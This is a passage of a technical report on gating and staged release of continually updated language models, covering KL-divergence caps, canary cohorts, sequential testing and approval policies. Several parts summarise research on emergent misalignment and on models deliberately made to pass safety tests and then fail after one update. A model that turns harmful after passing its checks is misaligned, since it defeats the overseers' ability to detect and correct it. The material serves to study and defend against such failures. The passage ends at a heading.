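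where the sum runs over all possible responses. D is zero when the two models behave identically, and its unit is the nat. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the candidate and averages ln[P(y)/Q(y)] over them. A cap is a rule that holds any candidate whose D exceeds a set figure.

Pinsker's inequality turns the cap into a statement about behaviour. For any behaviour A that can be recognised from the response,

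|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D/2).

With a cap of 0.02 nats per response, the right-hand side is √0.01 = 0.10, so no behaviour can become more than ten percentage points more or less common. If the reference version gives needlessly long answers 30% of the time, the candidate does so between 20% and 40% of the time. This guarantee is useful because it also applies to behaviours that no test covers.

The 0.02-nat cap on KL divergence limits rare behaviours only weakly. Suppose the reference version helps with a dangerous request once in 10,000 times. Under Pinsker's inequality, the candidate could help up to about 10% of the time, a thousandfold rise. The inequality is loose for such low rates, and an exact calculation gives a limit of about 0.63%, but that is still 63 times the old rate. Guaranteeing that the rate no more than doubles would require a cap of about 0.00004 nats, some 500 times tighter,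 which would probably leave the model unable to learn anything useful.

The guarantee can be weaker still if the cap is set per token, because divergence adds up over a response. A cap of 0.02 nats per token permits 10 nats over a 500-token answer, and at 10 nats the inequality rules out nothing. The cap also usually applies to an average over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them. If 99% of prompts show no change and 1% show a divergence of 2 nats, the average is still 0.02, yet 2 nats is enough to take a behaviour from 14% of answers to 100% on those prompts. A developer should therefore measure D separately on the prompts where a change would do most harm.

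Low-rank adapters, like those in Schröder's system, are another way to restrict the model during training. They let each block of weights change only along a small number of independent directions, called the rank, but don't limit how far the weights move along them. Kaczér and colleagues used rank-32 adapters throughout, and every case of misalignment above still occurred. They also cite later experiments that produced the effect with rank 1.

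Capping the size of the weight change may be counterproductive. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as reported by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller weight change than it needs to learn only a narrow bad habit.

A developer can also add a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the reference version. Kaczér and colleagues tried penalizing KL divergence and the distance between the model's activations and those of the reference version, and compared both penalties with steering and with mixing in extra safe examples. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Higher is better in the third column, which they used to check that the model could still learn from its data. The last column comes from separate training on arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings.

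| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions | Score on redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 20.2% | 51.3% | 37.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| 5% selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 38.5% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment on each of the four datasets, but it also stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic at all. How much the penalty impairs learning seems to depend on how much the new task differs from what the model already does. On questions in Faroese, the penalised model scored slightly higher than the unpenalised one, 44.6% against 41.6%.

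Most live updates make small adjustments to existing skills, so a penalty or cap might barely affect them. It would mainly restrict the occasional update that teaches something new, and a developer could send such updates to a person for review. A penalty only discourages movement, so the developer still has to measure D afterwards to know how far the candidate moved. The developer also has to apply the penalty in every cycle, because Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment returned after a little further training without it.

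The safe examples did best overall. Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary questions and answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They then removed refusals, because training on them had made the model less coherent. The essay on continual learning suggests a similar approach for live systems, with a small amount of training in good character before each daily redeployment. That looks practical, but the evidence so far comes from one-off training, not hundreds of successive updates.

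### Comparing the inside of two versions

Once the candidate exists, the developer can run the same prompts through it and the reference version and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, after training on a narrow subject, this difference reveals what the training was about. The researchers graded descriptions of the hidden training from 1 to 5. For a model with emergent misalignment, a description scored 5 only if it named the subject and warned that the training was unsafe.

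A batch of live feedback covers thousands of unrelated tasks, so the traces it leaves are probably fainter and harder to interpret. A more practical check is to measure how far the candidate has shifted along persona vectors for a few important traits, such as flattery or dishonesty, and compare this with the shifts from earlier, harmless updates. There is no accepted threshold for this measurement, so it should inform the release decision but not block it.

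The comparison can also find the examples responsible for a change. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) starts from a prompt that the old and new versions answer differently and takes the difference in activations between the two answers. It then computes a similar difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranks the pairs by how closely their direction matches the observed change. When the researchers altered the top-ranked pairs and retrained, the unwanted behaviour became less common, which is good evidence that those pairs had helped cause it. A developer could use this method to repair a batch after a candidate fails the gate, instead of discarding the whole cycle. Removing tainted data after a bad release is harder, because later updates may have built on it.

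### What a clean test says about the next update

All of these checks examine a particular update. Testing the current model thoroughly cannot replace them. Bakman and colleagues call a model aligned if it never gives any answer on a list of forbidden ones, and they prove that no amount of black-box testing, which looks only at a model's answers, can show whether an aligned model will stay aligned after an update. For any list of forbidden answers and any update data, however harmless, two models can exist that answer every question identically before the update, but after one training step on that data, one stays aligned and the other gives a forbidden answer.

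The formal proof covers a simplified network with spare capacity, trained for a single step on squared error, with only the last two layers changing. It excludes some degenerate cases and assumes that a model which stays aligned exists. Bakman and colleagues argue that the result extends to other measures of error. The proof shows that fragile models can exist but does not estimate how common they are.

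To test whether real language models could pass safety tests and then fail after one update, researchers deliberately trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to do so. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the fragile Llama model gave safe answers 95% of the time. After one training step on 32 ordinary examples, that fell to 8.5%. The normal Llama model's rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%.

The fragile model also mostly survived a training step on maths problems, which were unlike the data used to make it fragile. The researchers could not produce the effect with a step ten times smaller. They leave open whether ordinary training ever creates such a model, though the stability of the normal models is mildly reassuring.

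Testing every candidate after its update, as Cursor does, removes most of this worry, because the tests would reveal a sudden collapse in safety before release if the suite covers it. The theorem matters more for a developer that runs its full safety suite once a week and a short one in between. At 33 releases a week, the developer would be relying partly on a test of an earlier model for 32 of them, and Bakman and colleagues show that this inference is unsound. The theorem also matters for designs like Titans, where no test can be run between updates.

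The KL measurement could help check the model between full tests, if the developer runs it on harmful prompts as well as ordinary traffic. A fall in safe answers from 95% to 8.5%, as in the fragile Llama model, implies a divergence of at least 2.5 nats on those prompts, more than 100 times a cap of 0.02. The measurement uses sampled answers and the probabilities that both versions assign to them, so it avoids the expense of a grader and the risk that the grader is misled.

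## Staged rollouts and canary cohorts

Offline tests use tasks that a developer chose in advance, but live requests are more varied, so a developer usually tries a candidate that has passed those tests on live traffic in stages, each of which exposes more people. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how one team did this when it replaced the answering system of a conversational assistant. The team first replayed requests through the new system while the old one kept answering users. It then gave the new system a small share of live traffic, with an immediate fallback to the old one. After that, it expanded the new system by region and language, and kept the old one available until the migration ended.

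### Shadow traffic

Shadow traffic is a copy of live requests sent to the candidate model while the current model answers users. The developer records the candidate's answers but doesn't show them to users, so a bad answer does no harm.

Shadow traffic is most useful for finding faults that appear only under real load. An offline suite may run prompts one at a time, whereas a live server handles many together, and this alone can change an answer. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran 500 prompts through the same weights both singly and in batches of 50, and found that the most likely first token differed on 1% of the prompts. Shadow traffic also provides a large, fresh test set. The developer can measure flips or KL divergence on the past hour's requests instead of on a suite that dozens of earlier candidates have passed.

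Users never see the candidate's answers in shadow testing, so the developer can't learn how they would have reacted. This matters more for a deployment-learned update than for an ordinary one, because the training aimed to improve those reactions. For example, if the reward was whether an edit stayed in the codebase, shadow testing cannot show whether more of the candidate's edits would stay. In a conversation, the user's second message also replies to the incumbent's first answer, so the candidate can only continue a conversation that another model began.

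Agents are harder still to shadow, because two versions cannot both send the same email or delete the same file. The developer has to give the candidate a copied environment or replay the results that the incumbent's tools returned. Replay fails as soon as the candidate runs a command that the incumbent did not, because there is no recorded result to return. Meta, which shadows traffic for ordinary software, has found similar limits. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test tier cannot reproduce production's scale, mix of hardware and load on other services, but is useful for finding obvious defects with few resources.

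### Drawing the canary cohort

In a canary, some users see the candidate's answers, and the developer has to decide how to choose those users. If each request goes to one version or the other at random, a 1% canary reaches far more than 1% of users. Someone who makes 50 requests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer from the candidate (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and their conversation may switch models partway through. If the developer assigns each user to one version instead, 1% of users get the candidate and keep it for the length of the test. Assigning by session is a compromise that keeps each conversation on one version.

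The analysis has to count the same unit that the developer assigned to cohorts. A thousand answers to ten users are much weaker evidence than a thousand answers to a thousand users, because one user with an unusual project may cause most of the failures. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), for example, describes a streaming-video test in which the unit was the device.

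Random assignment is simple to implement. The server hashes each user's identifier together with a label for the test, which gives an effectively random number that stays the same for that user throughout the test. Users whose numbers fall in the lowest 1% of the range receive the candidate. Each update uses a new label, which selects a new cohort, so the same people do not receive every bad release.

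Volunteers are easier to recruit, and they have agreed to take the risk. But people who sign up for early versions are probably more experienced and more forgiving than most, so a difference between them and everyone else may come from the people rather than the update. Randomising among the volunteers solves that problem, but the result then applies only to volunteers. Milder forms of selection are common. For example, Cursor ran its published test of Composer behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, so the result covers only people who use that setting.

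### The control arm

Complaints can rise after a canary begins for reasons unrelated to the update. Requests change through the day and the week, and a new release of a popular programming library can make every model look worse overnight. Developers usually account for this with a control arm, a randomly chosen group that gets the incumbent during the same period. Changes in traffic affect both groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the update.

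A control arm does not remove every effect of changing traffic. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that when a developer updates a model in response to a shift in its inputs, the canary runs during the same shift, which may have corrupted the new version. Suppose that, at the start of a university term, beginners' questions make up much of the training data and much of the next day's canary traffic. The candidate may beat the incumbent fairly in the canary and then do worse once the mix returns to normal. Regression suites that cover the usual mix protect against this better than the control arm does.

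The developer should also fix the measures and limits before the canary starts, because otherwise someone can always find a measure on which the candidate looks good. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends this for the canary stage of any update that an agent generates for itself. Lonkar tested the proposal's statistics only in simulation.

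### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

A team running a canary wants to stop a bad update as soon as the evidence is clear, so it checks the results repeatedly. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team uses it once. If the team applies the test after each of ten equal batches of data, a harmless candidate has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix tested repeatedly in this way with the company's older canary tool, and that doing so can produce an unacceptable number of false alarms.

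A sequential test allows the team to look after every response. Suppose the incumbent fails on 1% of responses and the team wants to catch a candidate that fails on 2%. After n responses with k failures, the likelihood ratio states how much more probable the results are if the rate is 2% than if it is 1%:

LR = (0.02/0.01)ᵏ × (0.98/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each success lowers it by about 1%. The team stops the canary if the ratio reaches 20. After 500 responses, 10 failures give a ratio of about 7, so the canary continues, even though 10 in 500 is the bad rate of 2%. With 12 failures, the ratio is about 29, so the team stops the canary.

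The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, starts at 1, and on average never rises from one step to the next, the chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The likelihood ratio meets this condition when the true failure rate is 1%, because its average multiplier per response is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

A harmless candidate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being stopped, no matter how often the team checks the results. The stake in the *PACE* gate works on the same principle.

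By the same reasoning, the team can pass the candidate when the ratio falls to 1/20, which takes about 300 responses if none of them fail. A candidate that fails 2% of the time then has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the test needs roughly 800 responses on average to stop it. The test is much less sensitive to smaller increases in the failure rate. If the true rate is below about 1.44%, the ratio tends to fall, so a candidate that fails 1.3% of the time will usually pass even though it fails 30% more often than the incumbent.

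This version of the test assumes that the incumbent's failure rate stays at 1%. If a hard day pushed both versions to 2%, the test would attribute the increase to the candidate. With a control arm of equal size, the team can avoid this by looking only at which arm each failure came from. The chance that a given failure came from the candidate is 1/2 if the versions are equally good and 2/3 if the candidate fails twice as often. Each candidate failure multiplies the ratio by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and each control failure multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The ratio passes 20 when, for example, the candidate has 36 failures and the control has 18.

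That takes about 1,800 responses in each arm, more than twice as many as the candidate needed in the simpler test, but the result holds even if the overall failure rate changes during the day. With a larger control arm, the candidate would need fewer responses. Lindon and Malek developed similar sequential tests for comparing counts when rates vary over time, including the error counts of two software versions in a canary.

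Lindon and colleagues built sequential tests into the release process for Netflix's apps. In one canary, a new version made titles start more slowly after the user pressed play, and the test detected the delay at the 0.01 level after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on some devices, and the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method, which was designed to test the data only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

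These tests compare the whole distribution of a measure, because a release can leave the average delay unchanged and still produce more very long delays. Users of a language model may also care more about its worst answers than its average ones. The tests have a stopping rule for good releases too, and end once the team can be confident that any difference is smaller than a stated tolerance, which works like a non-inferiority margin.

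By the formulas in the Netflix paper, 10,000 observations locate a distribution to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence if the team checks once, and to within 2.8 points if it can check at any time. Continuous checking therefore needs about four times as much data for the same precision. A team can reduce the extra data it needs by predicting each result from what it knew about the device or user before the test, and then comparing only the part the prediction doesn't explain. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models* reports that this clearly shortened a canary test.

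### Raising the share

After a small canary, the developer raises the candidate's share of traffic in steps, perhaps to 5%, 20% and 50%, and checks the results at each step. For changes to a model's prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is five to ten times as long as Cursor's whole training cycle. Lonkar suggests matching the canary's size and length to the risk of the change, which makes sense if the developer can tell a risky update from a safe one beforehand.

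Larger rollout steps reveal rarer faults. If a candidate does something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000, a canary of 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of containing at least one case, while 30,000 sessions have a 95% chance. Larger steps also put the candidate under heavier load, which may reveal faults that a small canary does not.

Changing the candidate's share of traffic during a rollout can also make the pooled results misleading. Suppose the two versions are equally good and both fail on 1% of requests at night and 3% during the day, with 100,000 requests in each period. The candidate gets 1% of the traffic at night and 50% during the day. Over the whole period it fails on 2.96% of its requests and the incumbent on 1.67%, because most of the candidate's requests came during the day. The team should compare the two versions within each step and then combine the comparisons.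 Expansion by region causes a similar problem, so each new region needs its own control arm.

At full release the control arm disappears, unless the developer keeps a holdback group on an older version to measure slow effects. Without one, the developer can only compare current results with earlier ones, and changes in traffic can again be mistaken for changes in the model.

### Health checks at Meta

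KL and colleagues describe the largest of these systems in the recent literature. Every code and configuration change that enters production at Meta must pass the Service Health Checker, which covers thousands of services, including those running machine-learning models. Whenever a rollout moves from one phase to the next, the checker compares measures such as error rates on the updated machines with set limits. If a check fails, most pipelines return to the previous version automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

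A check has a query, a threshold and a list of phases. The query fetches the measure for the machines that have the change. The threshold determines whether the check passes, either with a fixed limit or by comparing the updated machines with a matched control group. Comparison works better for slow faults and for measures that rise and fall with traffic. The list restricts the check to certain phases, so that a check needing a lot of data does not run on a tiny canary.

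False alarms were the main difficulty. Engineers stopped investigating checks that often failed without cause, and each false alarm delayed the releases waiting behind it. Every day, Meta now labels the checker's past verdicts as right or wrong, using evidence such as whether engineers later shipped the same change again. From these labels it estimates each check's precision, the share of alarms that point to a real fault, and its recall, the share of real faults that set off an alarm. The owner of a check can also test a proposed threshold on 30 days of past data before adopting it.

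Over a year, the false-positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was about half a point too low. KL and colleagues do not state the exact denominator of this rate. If it is the share of alarms that were false, as the audit suggests, precision rose from about 88% to about 97%. They give no company-wide figure for recall, a serious gap because loosening every threshold would also reduce false alarms and, as they note, a check loose enough never to fail catches nothing.

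Most teams never changed the default checks that came with a new service, so improving the defaults did more overall than helping individual teams write better checks. A developer of language models could expect something similar, but the defaults (errors, memory, processor load) don't measure whether an answer is right.

### A four-stage scheme for models

Wu and Xu propose a release process for language models. The same weights behave slightly differently under different serving programs, so Wu and Xu set limits on those differences in what they call a contract. Every change, including new weights, goes through an offline check, shadow traffic and a canary on a small fraction of requests before full promotion. After promotion, a sample of requests still goes to a trusted reference setup for comparison.

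The contract gives each limit a severity level. The lowest level only records a breach. The middle level freezes the promotion or sends the affected kind of request to a safer configuration, and the highest returns all traffic to the reference. During the canary, the router calculates a health score,

h = 1 − the largest value of (measured amount ÷ its limit).

If latency is at 80% of its limit and every other measure is further below its own limit, the score h is 0.2. A negative score means that at least one measure has exceeded its limit. The router serves the candidate while the score is high enough, moves the affected requests to the safer configuration if the score falls, and abandons the candidate if it falls further.

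The limits apply separately to slices of traffic, such as long prompts or medical and legal questions. The experiments support this part of the design well. In three configurations using a common lower-precision number format, 9% to 11% of all 500 prompts exceeded a limit on how far next-token probabilities could move. This was within the 15% allowance, so a check on the total would have passed all three. But among the 62 prompts on which the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, 27% to 34% exceeded the limit.

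Wu and Xu tested only the offline stage, on one model with 7 billion weights, and only the first token of each answer. They kept the weights fixed and changed the program that ran them. An update learned during deployment is supposed to change the model's answers, so a limit on change that suits a new serving program may be too strict for new weights. For weight updates, a developer would have to rely more on limits for refusals, reward and safety, and there is no evidence yet from the scheme about where to set those limits.

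### Wrong answers do not raise errors

Unlike a video that fails to start, a confident wrong answer doesn't log an error, so the developer has to infer failure from what users do next, such as retrying, clicking thumbs-down or deleting the code. These signals are weak. Suppose users complain about 5% of bad answers and 0.5% of good ones, and an update raises the share of bad answers from 10% to 12%. Complaints then rise from 0.95% to 1.04% of answers. The developer would need about 150,000 answers in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a single test. If the developer could judge every answer correctly, about 3,000 in each arm would be enough.

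Few products have both feedback as direct and traffic as high as Cursor's Tab. Users accept or reject each suggestion within moments, and at the 400 million requests a day that Jackson and colleagues reported, a 1% canary would receive about 46 requests a second.

For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends automatic limits on unusual patterns of tool use and on data-leak alerts during a canary, and continued monitoring of refusals afterwards. A sudden rise in file deletions is a good reason to stop a canary early. Normal tool use is much weaker evidence that the update is good, since an agent can use its tools in the usual way and still write worse code.

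### Agent tasks outlast the canary

Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and hear from users only every few hours. A short canary would then miss faults that appear only in long tasks. If half of an agent's tasks take ten minutes and half take three hours, none of the longer tasks would start and finish within a one-hour canary.

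The timing of failures can also bias the comparison. If a candidate gives up quickly on hard tasks while the incumbent works on them for hours before failing, more of the candidate's failures fall inside the canary window, and it looks worse than it is. Conversely, a candidate that has become slower to give up looks better than it is. A fair comparison requires keeping every task started during the canary on the version that began it and waiting until all of them end before deciding, which may take longer than training the next update.

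### Canary data and the next update

Canary data can become training data for the next update. Suppose 5% of users get the candidate and the developer then promotes it. The next round of training starts from the candidate's weights, but 95% of the conversations recorded during the canary came from the incumbent. Only 5% are on-policy, and Jackson and colleagues say their training signal is noisy and needs large batches. They also say data from another version makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The developer can accept that risk, train on a small batch, or wait for a new round of data after full release. Jackson and colleagues describe no canary stage for Composer, although they may have left it out.

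If the developer rejects the candidate, its conversations need to be handled separately, because they contain the faults that led to the rejection and the trainer would be learning from a version that nobody intends to use. They may still help the developer find out what went wrong. In either case, each record has to identify the version that produced it, and the survey recommends storing the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy together.

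A canary also has effects outside the training data. Code that the candidate wrote stays in the user's project after the test, and the incumbent then has to work with it. A developer who reuses the same people in the next canary may be measuring the effects of the previous one.

### Serving faults that look like bad weights

Answers can get worse for reasons other than the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three server faults that intermittently worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A configuration error introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters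 into answers to English questions. The third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and sometimes made the model drop its most probable next word.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to small canary groups first, but these checks did not catch the faults. The evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also affected different platforms at different rates, so engineers could not identify a single cause from user reports. The share of requests a fault affects is a poor measure of how many people it reaches. During the period of the routing error, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming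 tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing error. A developer releasing new weights every five hours would have shipped up to 144 checkpoints in that time, and any of them could have seemed to be the cause. A control arm helps if the fault affects the servers for both versions, because both arms get worse together and the difference between them stays near zero. The developer also has to track overall quality to notice that both have declined. If the fault affects only the canary's servers, it looks like a bad update. The developer can check this by loading the incumbent's weights onto those servers and repeating the comparison. If the answers are still worse, the new weights are not the cause.

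Other experiments can also make a canary's results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its products in March and April 2026 that affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules and together looked like a general decline in the models. One introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session. An unrelated change to how the tool displays that reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, so the engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

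## How small losses and errors add up over many updates

The checks described so far evaluate one candidate update at a time. A developer with a five-hour training cycle runs them about 4.8 times a day, or 1,750 times a year. At that rate, a gate that is rarely wrong about any single update can still let the model get steadily worse, or block good updates every day.

### Small losses in the same direction

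Suppose a gate accepts any candidate that scores no more than 0.1 point below the incumbent. If every update loses the full 0.1 point, 50 updates lose 5 points without any of them breaking the rule. At about five updates a day, that takes ten days. Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep when it occurs over a series of drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before. The equivalent for models is cumulative regression.

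A loss of 0.1 point is usually too small for a gate to measure. If 5% of test items flip between versions, showing that a loss is below 0.1 point takes about 310,000 items. A developer is more likely to use 3,100 items and a one-point margin. An equally good candidate then passes 80% of the time, and a candidate that is 0.1 point worse passes 72% of the time. If the trainer produces 50 candidates in a row that are each 0.1 point worse than the version they would replace, about 36 of them ship and the model loses about 3.6 points.

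Small changes add up like this only if most of them have the same sign. If each update were equally likely to gain or lose 0.1 point, the typical net change after 50 updates would be about 0.7 points. Live learning can push steadily in one direction, however, because the reward covers only some of what users care about. A coding model rewarded for accepted edits might get slightly worse at explaining its work with each update, and the reward would not correct this.

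### Errors that multiply

A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate would hold about 88 harmless candidates a year (0.05 × 4.8 × 365). With 20 independent measures instead of one, the false-alarm rate would be 64%, as worked out earlier, and the gate would hold about three harmless candidates a day. Engineers would probably stop investigating the alarms, as they did at Meta.

The opposite error is shipping a bad candidate. Suppose one candidate in ten is worse than the incumbent by exactly the non-inferiority margin. With a test at the 5% level, about nine such candidates would ship each year.

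A gate can require a candidate to pass a non-inferiority test on every one of the 20 measures. This rule needs no correction for the number of measures, because a candidate that is too weak on one of them still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. However, the rule can block many good candidates. If the 20 tests are independent and each passes an equally good candidate 80% of the time, only about 1% of such candidates pass all of them. Raising that to 80% would require a 98.9% pass rate on each test, which takes about 2.5 times as many items per measure. Real measures overlap, so the effect is smaller in practice, but each added measure still requires more test items or blocks more good updates.

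### Which earlier version to compare with

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed letting companies update medical software under a plan it approves in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked what decision rule such a plan should contain. They treated the problem as online hypothesis testing, in which tests keep arriving and each decision must come before the later candidates are known.

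They first defined an acceptable replacement as a version that is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. For a program that detects a disease, the measures might be sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

Even if each update is an acceptable replacement for the version before it, the final version can be an unacceptable replacement for the original. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and one update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125. The next lowers specificity by 0.025 and raises sensitivity by 0.0125. Both updates are acceptable, but together they lower sensitivity and specificity by 0.0125 each. After ten such pairs, each has fallen by 0.125.

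Comparing every candidate with the first version limits the total loss to one margin, but it can also let a new version lose all the improvements made since then. If the model has gained eight points since its first release, a candidate that loses ten points is only two points below the first version and could pass a test that allows a five-point loss.

Feng and colleagues therefore also studied rules that compare each candidate with all the versions approved so far. On each measure, the candidate has to stay within the margin of the best of those versions.

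### How an error allowance works

Comparing each update with more earlier versions does not solve the problem of repeated testing, so Feng and colleagues added an error allowance. Their first policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of recent time steps. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per 15-step window.

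1. The developer proposes a candidate. The policy assigns its tests an error rate, taken from whatever remains of the 0.2. Spread evenly over the window, this is about 0.013 per candidate, much stricter than the usual 0.05.
2. The policy compares the candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with the next oldest, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Every comparison can use the full error rate, because a bad candidate has to get past at least one version that it is not fit to replace.
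3. The tests use data collected after the developer proposed the candidate. The policy may check the results at several time steps, dividing the candidate's error rate among them, until a waiting period ends.
4. The candidate goes into service if it passes every comparison.
5. When the tests drop out of the 15-step window, their share of the allowance becomes available again.

The last step keeps the policy working over a long period. With an infinite window, the policy would use up its allowance and never regain it, so later candidates would face ever stricter tests, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. However, a limited window gives a weaker guarantee. A year of five-hour updates contains about 117 windows of 15 steps, so a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window would permit up to 23 a year.

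The second policy also lets the developer earn a larger allowance. Some approved versions become benchmarks, which must beat the previous benchmark on at least one measure without being worse on any other. Over each window, the error rates must satisfy

sum of error rates ≤ 0.2 × (1 + number of new benchmarks).

The allowance doubles with one new benchmark and triples with two. Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could otherwise collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other. The policy tests benchmarks under a separate allowance to limit how much chance gains can increase the first one.

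The resulting guarantee concerns the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements. Gao and colleagues' TRUST gate for language-model agents gives a related guarantee about the share of accepted updates that are bad.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program with a margin of 0.05 and a window of 15 steps, running each case 50 times. In the first case, the candidates followed the alternating pattern above for 200 steps. In the second, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement, for 100 steps in total. The table gives the expected number of bad approvals in the worst window and the sensitivity of the final version. Specificity was within half a percentage point of sensitivity in every row.

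| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Accept every update | not reported | not reported | 15.00 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
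| Compare with all, fixed allowance | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| Compare with all, allowance grows with benchmarks | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

When the candidates steadily got worse, the rule that compares each update with the last approved version lost about seven points, although it tested every update at the 5% level. These candidates were designed to defeat it. When the candidates' performance rose and fell, this rule did best, both at the end and on average over the run, because its tests were less strict and it approved improvements sooner.

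Comparing candidates with the first version had the opposite result. The rule did well under steady decline, but once the model had improved, even a poor candidate could beat the first version. The rule therefore approved about 42 updates in 100 steps, and performance swung up and down.

When every candidate was a real improvement, the two policies with error allowances were slowest to benefit. When each proposal gained four points, average sensitivity over the run was about 75% with the fixed allowance, 77% when comparing with the last version and 79% when accepting everything. The best policy therefore depends on the likely faults in the candidates. If most updates are good and the bad ones are obviously bad, comparing with the last version is enough. Comparing with older versions matters when updates steadily push towards worse behaviour, which is more likely when the training reward leaves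 something out.

A developer that ships 1,750 updates a year would find it hard to test every candidate against every earlier version. It could instead test each candidate against the incumbent, to catch sudden losses, and against one reference version, to limit the total loss. On a fixed test set, the developer can save the reference version's answers instead of rerunning it. With 3,100 items and a one-point margin, a candidate two points below the reference would pass less than once in a thousand tries.

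The reference version should be replaced only when a new version has proved clearly better, like the benchmark in the second policy. If the developer replaced it every week with any version that was non-inferior within a one-point margin, the model could lose 52 points in a year.

### When the users change

The guarantees above assume that the mix of cases stays roughly constant. Feng and colleagues simulated a changing mix in which two versions alternated as the better one. Their policy approved updates that looked good at the time but soon became worse. The final version had a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% for the first. They recommend checking that the quality ranking of versions stays roughly the same before using these policies. They also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

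Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addressed this problem by adding two assumptions. First, the population changes gradually, so no version's average loss can jump by more than a known amount from one step to the next. Second, the system can decline to answer for a known penalty, for example by referring a patient to a doctor.

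The method runs several approval policies side by side, including never answering and approving everything. Each policy j has a weight, and after each step

new weight of j ∝ old weight of j × exp(−λ × loss of j),

where λ controls how quickly the weights react. Policies that have recently done badly lose influence. If c is the cost of declining to answer, the method keeps the average loss over the whole period at or below c plus a chosen margin.

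This guarantee is rather weak. In Feng's simulations, the loss assigned to declining equalled the first version's loss and the margin was 60% of that, so an average loss 1.6 times the first version's would still have met the guarantee. The method did much better than this, and with twelve policies to choose from, it matched or beat the best single policy in all four simulated settings.

Feng also tested the method on real online reviews. A program trained on reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings, then left unchanged, had an average error of 0.85 at first and 1.15 a decade later, so freezing a model does not protect its users from change. Feng's method did almost as well on these reviews as the best fixed policy, which tested each update.

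The guarantee would be difficult to apply to a chatbot. Declining to answer has no fixed penalty when a person is waiting for help, and falling back to a reference version isn't equivalent to declining at a fixed penalty, because that version may also get worse as requests change. The method also needs correct labels for recent cases. A coding assistant can get some of these from automatic tests, but most conversations provide none.

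### One allowance for a model's lifetime

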